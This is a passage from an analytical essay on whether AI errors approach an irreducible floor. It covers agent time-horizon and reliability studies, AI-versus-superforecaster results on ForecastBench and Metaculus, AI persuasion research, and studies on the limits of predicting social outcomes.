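e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall timescale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows how k affects the results for an agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour.

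| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task at 90% success | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

So the agent does better on long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. Even k = 0.6 doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.5's results, since it implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. Ord had expected the model to have a lower, more human-like k, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord says he is puzzled.

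He also warns that nobody knows the 99% time horizon. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Finding out how long an agent can work with 99% reliability will require measuring it directly, and METR reports that it had too few tasks to do that even for 95%.

#### Harder tasks or accumulating errors

A falling curve can come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. An agent would complete 47% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then predict 22% for two-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 44%, because it would fail nearly all the hard tasks within the first hour and complete most of the easy ones. Ord mentioned this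 possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however good the data. Running an agent twice on each task provides more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both chances are 44%.

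By the same logic, an agent with constant failure rates should have a time horizon four times shorter if it has to succeed in four runs out of four. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this means failure rates rise as a task goes on, the opposite of what Ord concluded. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, Zhao's estimates are statistically incompatible with a constant or falling average rate. On the updated tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the times humans take.

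Zhao's test also relies on assumptions, including that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. Zhao also offers a simpler explanation, that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. In METR's repeated runs, agents either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent draws from the predicted success rate. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to tell the explanations apart.

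If the simpler explanation is right, LeCun's argument is considerably weaker. Agents would be failing long tasks mainly because long tasks more often include something they can't do but a better model may be able to. Bad luck over many steps would matter much less.

#### More recent horizons

METR has since changed its tasks and its calculations. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) raised the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes, but *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

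The tasks also differ from many jobs because a computer can score them, the agent works alone, and there are few limits on the resources it can use. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all two-day office assignments. But the horizon has grown by a factor of at least 16 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, so errors didn't stop progress at that point, and forecasters now extrapolate from the same trend.

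### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Time horizons combine capability and reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measured the two separately in a study first released in February 2026. A later version corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated consistency and adds newer models, for a total of 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest date from early 2024, and the newest are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

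The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and can issue refunds and change bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. They also asked the agents how confident they were, and had a language model check whether the agents broke any rules. This gave them twelve measures of reliability, most of which they combined into an overall score.

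Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall score. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The individual measures tell us more:

- Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules.
- Agents coped well with failing tools, but some still did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.
- On GAIA, agents became no better at telling which of their answers were right, and some of the newest became worse.
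- Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy comes from how the study measures consistency. A model that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent, so if it learns to do the task half the time, it becomes more capable but scores as less reliable. The overall score also drops if an agent reaches the right answer by a different route or at a different cost each time, which many users wouldn't mind. Most models also already handled failing tools so well that they had little room to improve.

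The study is still good evidence that rising accuracy doesn't automatically make agents dependable. But 26 airline tasks are a small sample, and the researchers tried only one way of connecting the models to their tools on each benchmark.

The study gives no sign of a minimum failure rate that agents can't get below. If an agent succeeds on three of five attempts with the same instructions and tools, and didn't just guess, the task must have contained enough information to succeed, so the two failures are reducible. Much of the variation came from the computers running the agent, including tiny rounding differences that depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Engineers can remove those differences, but an agent that always gives the same answer may still be wrong.

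The faulty airline tasks also show that flaws in a test can make errors look unavoidable. On the full set of 50, agents looked more overconfident, partly because the answer key was wrong for some tasks they had solved correctly. CIFAR-10's labels similarly made estimates of the Bayes error too high.

### Where missing information remains

Few of these errors meet the definition of irreducible. If nobody has ever published a person's birthday, no system can do better than a 1-in-365 guess. That gap in its knowledge is irreducible, but the system can still avoid a false answer by abstaining. In the halting problem, all the necessary information is available, but no program can use it to find the answer in every case. Invented references, miscounted letters and inconsistent refunds are reducible, even if developers don't yet know how to eliminate them.

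Irreducible uncertainty can cause some failures on long tasks, because some steps depend on things that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent arranges a conference perfectly, but each of ten suppliers has an independent 2% chance of cancelling at the last moment. The original plan will work only about 82% of the time, and even a far more intelligent agent couldn't have predicted which suppliers would cancel. But if the agent can replace a supplier nine times in ten, the conference will have everything it needs about 98% of the time.

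## AI and human forecasters compared on world events

An agent arranging a conference can replace a supplier who cancels, but a forecaster can only predict the result of an election. Forecasting contests between people and AI systems are therefore a fairly direct test of the claim that present performance is close to the error floor. If trained people are already near that floor, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving.

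### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor made this claim in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many other areas, they think irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They name two such areas and make a prediction about each:

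- In forecasting, AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and especially if the teams have simple automated tools.
- In persuasion, AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own self-interest.

Both predictions allow AI to match trained humans, so only a system that clearly outperforms them would refute either one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. Suppose a team gives a 90% chance to events that happen 80% of the time. A machine that gave the same events an 80% chance would improve on the team's Brier score by 0.01, and people could reasonably disagree about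 whether that lead is meaningful.

In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and his co-authors, who include people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expect rare errors to keep AI out of work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029. In a guide to the original essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to prepare for unforeseeable effects of AI instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Neither statement establishes how good AI can become at forecasting elections.

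### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. Every two weeks, it gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about future events, so the answers can't be in their training data (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

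Half the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025. For market questions, forecasters on the main leaderboard also receive the market's probability, usually from ten days before their answers are due. The two halves count equally.

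The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and recent AI systems have answered entirely different ones. Raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose Ana scores 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and Ben scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.12. Ana has the better raw score, but Ben ranks higher because he beat the market by 0.02 while she did worse than it by 0.01.

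Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. This works if enough forecasters answer some of the same questions. The language model GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depends on other models that answered some questions from each set.

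### ForecastBench scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the superforecasters ranked first on ForecastBench, and the public's median forecast came second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd. The superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.131 for GPT-4, from 2023. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

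The Institute then invited outside teams to compete using any tools they liked. Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these entries had reduced the gap to 0.017. xAI let its model search the web and averaged eight of its forecasts for each question. Another company, Cassi, combined forecasts from several models.

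AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score. Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour machines that can look up a lot of figures.

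The Institute tested whether Cassi's system was as accurate overall as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally good, a difference as large as the one observed would be common. They may still differ, because a test with limited data can miss a real gap. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

Later figures were just as close. By then, ForecastBench had switched to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In a column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic in September, Harford gave scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public. Language models without special preparation scored a little over 61, so only specialised systems had caught up with the superforecasters.

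### Professional forecasters against a team of bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and machines on the same questions at nearly the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes its spring 2026 tournament. Ten of the site's Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their past accuracy, answered 99 questions about politics, economics, technology and other subjects. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots, or automated forecasting systems, answered in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

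Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, which prevented it from picking bots that had merely been lucky on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On these questions, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the Pros gave an event a 75% chance, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.6/0.75), or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better.

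| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened, while a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score with a p-value of 0.935, which implies the approximate interval in the table. The change from spring to summer was not statistically significant.

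Individually, most Pros were still better than most bots. In a combined ranking, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The bots gained more from being grouped into a team, but only if the team was selective; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

The improvement since 2025 is too large to be luck, although the questions also changed between tournaments. The bots may also have had a small advantage because they answered last and could use news that appeared after a Pro had stopped looking. In the spring, the bots scored 3.47 on questions with numerical answers, −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

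In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pro forecasters by the middle of 2027. The projection was based on ordinary models with a standard prompt, and the teams of specialised bots nearly matched the Pros much sooner.

### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions each season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup.

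AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the cup, which ended on 5 September, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer, but when he wrote this, three bots from other developers were in the cup's top five.

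A result like this could easily occur if people and bots were equally good. If ten people and ten bots had equal skill and were well ahead of everyone else, a bot would win half the time, and bots would take both of the top two places 24% of the time. The questions in one season may also be related, so a forecaster who is right about one war can gain points on several questions.

The cup differs in other ways from the contest that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Its human entrants compete alone and aren't necessarily the best in the world. It rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer the longest, which helps a bot that can constantly revise its forecasts. The next cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

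Profits from betting are another sign of skill. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is hard to explain by luck alone, but it doesn't show that his AI forecasts better than a trained team. Astral Codex Ten points out that a machine can search hundreds of small markets every week for mistakes that a skilled person would recognise but wouldn't have time to find. The developer didn't expect to repeat the result, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

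### The age of the human forecasts

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has published the most detailed objections to the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who stopped competing in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better than individuals, and they had little chance to update their forecasts. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch adds that today's systems answer completely different questions from the ones those people answered, and calls for a proper competition.

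The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until those results are out, the claim of parity on ForecastBench depends on the 2024 forecasts. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same weakness if people again forecast only once.

The objection about teams is only partly right. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, which removes many individual mistakes but doesn't include what they would have learned from discussion. The Metaculus tournaments are a better comparison in this respect because the Pros are a current team who can talk to each other, and the bots nearly matched them too.

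The difference in questions matters if the human forecasters happened to get questions on which the market is easier to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, found that forecasters in general do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, and that the superforecasters had more such questions. But correcting for this changed the superforecasters' lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

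Scores on the new index are also hard to compare across dates. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts had not changed. The index adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each forecaster's adjusted score, and the questions whose outcomes became known over the summer were harder.

Good Judgment also complains that some market questions are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This fairly challenges the claim that market questions test judgement about unprecedented events. It also makes ForecastBench a weaker test of the essay's prediction, which concerns geopolitics. A system could match people overall while being worse at forecasting elections, if it were better at forecasting stock prices and weather records.

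### Copying the market price

A forecaster who receives a good market price can do well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 almost copied the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's early 2026 entry used the price more selectively, with a language model reviewing any forecast that differed greatly from the market's. This review improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

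Dominus measured how much seeing the market price helps AI models forecast. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the price and once without. On market questions, the models typically scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than answering 50% to everything, and 68.1 with it. A program that copied the price would have scored 70.9. Most of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the people whose bets had set the price, and the models lost some of the price's accuracy when they departed from it.

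Copying market prices can't explain the best results, though. In August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, both well above a copier's score. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts, so comparing them with Cassi's system is fairer than the objection implies.

It is less certain that either AI or human forecasters can beat the market. Dominus compared 527 entrants with a more recent market price, from the day forecasts were due, and 442 did significantly worse than that price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, because some of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

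Dominus argues that these two results should be accepted because others had singled out both entrants before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it was doing so well on the same leaderboard.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and reports that leading language models added almost no information to the market price. In the only round with published human forecasts, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and a finding about language models in general may not apply to a specialised system such as Cassi's.

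In a separate Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s. But if that probability was 92%, the market's Brier score was only 0.0064, compared with zero for the superforecasters. The US central bank normally makes eight such decisions a year, so it would take a long time to establish from differences this small who forecasts better.

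If AI systems rely on market prices, any future plateau in their accuracy will also be harder to interpret. A system that stays close to the market price will level off near the accuracy of the people who set it, even if a much better forecast is possible.

### Conditional and long-range forecasts

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose a certain policy. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the Institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

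Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Suppose voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already in trouble. A crash would then be more likely after a Democratic victory, even if the victory did nothing to cause it. Researchers can't rerun an election to see whether a different result would have prevented a crash, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them check an AI system's causal forecasts directly, although skill at predicting a game may not carry over to real policy.

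Long-range AI forecasts are almost untested, since a twenty-year forecast made today takes twenty years to check. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions with known outcomes were mostly those with the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

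These gaps leave open whether AI has caught up with people in the forecasts that matter most to governments and companies. If people still forecast better from the same information, AI's extra error is reducible, so the gaps are not evidence of an error floor.

### Matching people and exceeding them

So far, AI systems have matched trained humans on short-range questions, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. These results therefore don't support the suggestion in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that the prediction may already have failed. In spring 2026, the upper bound of the bot team's interval against the Pros was only 2.37, so the bots were unlikely to have a large lead.

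But parity isn't much evidence for the prediction either, because a system on its way to far greater accuracy would also match people at some point. The two sides disagree about what happens next. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later. It says a plateau at the human level would be a reason to take similar claims about persuasion and research more seriously. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* doubts that progress will simply continue, but thinks a plateau in forecasting would support the wider "normal technology" view less than Astral Codex Ten suggests.

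The tournaments are also too small to detect a modest lead. Judging from the spring results, the score on a single question typically varied by about 18 points around the average. A tournament would need about 320 questions for a 2-point lead to be statistically significant, and nearly 1,300 for a 1-point lead, but Metaculus used 99. A bot team could be slightly but consistently better than the Pros for years before these tournaments showed it.

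A large lead would show up sooner. If the bots beat the Pros by 20 points, as the Pros beat them in 2025, 99 questions would be plenty to show it. To refute the prediction, the lead would have to appear on geopolitical questions and against a team of people with simple tools. As more people use AI in their research, it will also become harder to know what they would have forecast without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much better than people a machine could become, which is a separate question from whether one is already better.

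### Persuasion

The evidence against the essay is stronger for persuasion, but it comes from a different task. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

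Champion debaters and professional canvassers are trained humans, and a threefold difference is meaningful by ordinary standards. The result therefore counts against the essay's general claim that humans are close to the limit of persuasion. If canvassers had been raising nearly as much as possible, no system could have raised three times as much.

The prediction was specifically about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier study in which AI systems tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such a test doesn't necessarily show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. Changing someone's opinion in a debate tests the prediction even less directly, because the person may lose nothing by changing their mind.

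Donors give up money too, so someone who can raise three times as much for a charity might also raise more for a fraud. But a donor may be glad to have given, while a fraud victim would refuse if they understood what was happening. Testing the prediction properly would mean trying to persuade people to harm themselves, which researchers can't ethically do beyond small, reversible losses. Records of real frauds could supply some evidence if investigators could tell which ones used AI and how often the attempts succeeded.

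## How much room is left above the best forecasts

Forecasting tournaments compare forecasters only with each other, so they can't show how far the best ones are from the lowest achievable error. To find out, researchers have given many teams the same detailed data, interviewed people whose lives those teams failed to predict, and simulated events whose causes they knew exactly.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

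In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how life had turned out for a group of American teenagers, in a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes from age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. They had to predict those outcomes for the other half.

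The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always predicting the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be without any information about the individual child.

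A model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they mostly failed on the same children. This suggests a cleverer method would not have helped much with these data. But every team learned from the same 2,121 families, so they could all have missed the same patterns. Young's neural networks likewise made similar predictions while lacking information that other data would have supplied. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. The organisers say predictability probably varies with the outcome, the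 data and the time between them.

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who knew each family's chance exactly would have an R² of only 0.03, because most families in both groups keep their homes. A charity with a limited budget would still want to know which families have five times the risk.

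### Interviews with the families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, investigated why the predictions had failed. They interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families, focusing on children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best algorithm had predicted. They separated irreducible error from learning error, which arises when an algorithm misjudges the average outcome for children with identical data.

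The interviews revealed several kinds of missing information. The father of one girl, whom the researchers call Bella, died after the period the data covered, and she then began to struggle at school. The algorithm predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy called Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he had attended an online school from his basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs.

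Other relevant facts already existed at the time of the survey, but it missed them or recorded them too roughly. A girl called Lola had grandparents and an elderly neighbour who helped look after her, and she did better than predicted. Another girl, Hennessey, had a mother who sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option, so the algorithm couldn't distinguish her from children with much milder problems.

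Nobody could have known the date of the father's death years ahead, but parents' ages and medical histories would show which children are more likely to lose one. Ian Lundberg therefore went too far when he told Nautilus that no computational method can improve a prediction in such a case. The error for Charles also depends on the choice of a single term. His average over several years would probably have been easier to predict.

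Some of the error was probably learning error. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000, a model of their separate and pairwise effects would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from about 2,000 families. Data on more families would reduce only learning error. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the algorithm would have more to learn.

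The interviews therefore show how missing information could have spoiled particular predictions, but not how much of the total error it caused. It is easy to find an explanation once you know the result, and some children who lose a parent keep getting good grades. The researchers took precautions against hindsight, such as having someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview, but the families knew what had happened. A stronger test would be to record events like a parent's death for every family and see how much the predictions improve. The researchers found no short list of extra questions that they thought would help greatly.

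### Perfect knowledge in a simulation

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used simulations, which can be repeated thousands of times, to study how links spread on Twitter. They first tried to predict how often people would share real links, using 852 million posts from February 2015 and only information available before each link was posted. The best model had an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete information. A single variable, how often people had shared the same user's earlier posts, did almost as well as all the variables together.

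They then built a simulated network of 7 million users, in which everyone who shares a link has a fixed chance, set by the link's infectiousness, of passing it to each neighbour. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 8 million combinations of starting user and infectiousness. A forecaster in this world knows both exactly, so any error comes from chance.

When all links were equally infectious, at about the level that best matched Twitter, the forecaster's R² was 0.93. When infectiousness varied between links by 15%, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each link's infectiousness. This is probably because more infectious links produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more. Small errors in the forecaster's estimates of infectiousness also lowered R² substantially. In one set of simulations, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%.

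These results imply very different minimum errors for real links. The best real model left 52% of the variance unexplained. Almost nine-tenths of that error is reducible if the highest possible R² is 0.93, but less than a quarter is reducible if it is 0.60.

The simulation also has a built-in error floor, because the computer decides at random whether each person shares a link. A real person's decision may depend on their interests or whether they are awake, and a forecaster who knew such things would have a lower floor. The models for real links were fairly crude. They used a link's source and general topic, but couldn't measure whether a joke was funny. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their network is a dramatic simplification. Still, the simulation shows that knowing exactly how good something is may not be enough to predict its success, if success depends on a long chain of chance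 events.

A forecaster who waits to see how a link first spreads can do much better, because early success tends to bring more success. Waiting lowers the error floor, just as fresher information does for oil prices, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide what to post.

### Markets and simple models

Sports offer another way to look for the floor, because there are thousands of games to predict and people bet a lot of money on them. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models. Their model for American football gives the home team this chance of winning:

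0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

The 0.58 is the historical share of games won by home teams, and the win rates cover each team's last 16 games. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8 of theirs, the home team's chance is about 70%. The formula ignores everything else, including injuries and the weather.

A prediction market and a simple model estimated how much money each film would make in its opening weekend. The model used only the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it. The baseline in the table ignores which teams are playing or which film is opening.

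| Method | Typical error in a football game's final margin | Typical error in a film's opening revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 13.3 points | Wrong by a factor of 1.9 |
| Simple model | 13.7 points | Wrong by a factor of 2.0 |
| Baseline | 14.5 points | Wrong by a factor of 6.7 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's for football, and 6% smaller for films on the study's logarithmic scale. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study and writes the newsletter AGI Friday, has used these results to argue that AI forecasting may soon level off. If a market of well-informed people barely beats a model with three numbers, most of the remaining error may be irreducible.

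Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. He also points out that the football market's 0.4-point improvement on the simple model is substantial, since it is half the 0.8 points gained from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

The 2010 study partly anticipated the point about sports. When Goel and colleagues looked only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the market's lead over the simple model remained small. The film market's lead was also small, though nobody designs films to make their revenue unpredictable. But in a blog post with the same title as the study, Goel (2010) accepted that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

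Geopolitics may be one of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the football market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%, while Metaculus's Pro Forecasters do about 0.13 better on mostly geopolitical questions. Alexander concludes that the limits found in sports don't apply to world events.

He is right about that, but a large improvement over chance doesn't show that the Pros have room to improve further. Suppose half the questions in a tournament have a 1% chance of a "yes" and the other half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who knows these chances will have an expected Brier score of 0.13, which is 0.12 better than answering 50% every time. Nobody could do better with the same information. The Pros' advantage over chance could similarly come from questions that are easy for anyone who follows the news.

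### Combining a forecast with the market

A more direct test is whether adding another forecast improves the market's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. But the system's forecasts combined with the market's did better than the market's alone.

This can happen when the market and the AI system make different mistakes. Suppose the best possible probability for an event is 70%, the market gives 60% and the AI system gives 85%. The reducible part of the expected Brier score is the squared distance from 70%, so it is 0.01 for the market and 0.0225 for the AI system. Their average, 72.5%, has a reducible error of only 0.0006. If the market had already made the best possible use of all available information, no combination could be expected to improve on it.

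The result is therefore evidence that market forecasts are above the error floor. It partly conflicts with the Vaticinus Research preprint, which found that ordinary language models added almost nothing to the market price, although a specialised system may do better. Tests on past questions can also overstate an AI system's skill if its search results reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, says that such leaks or statistical noise could still explain claims of parity with superforecasters. A test on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows would be more convincing.

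### Three estimates of the best possible score

Alexander also tried to estimate how well the best possible AI forecaster could do. He used a Metaculus scale on which answering 50% to every question scores about −20, an average person scores about 0, and perfect foresight scores about 100. Professional forecasters score about 35 and the best specialised AI systems about 30. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50.

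He makes three estimates, which he calls anchors. Each assumes that AI's lead over the best people will eventually be as large as some lead that already exists:

- If AI gains as much over the best people as prediction markets gained over simple models in the 2010 study, it will reach a score of 56.
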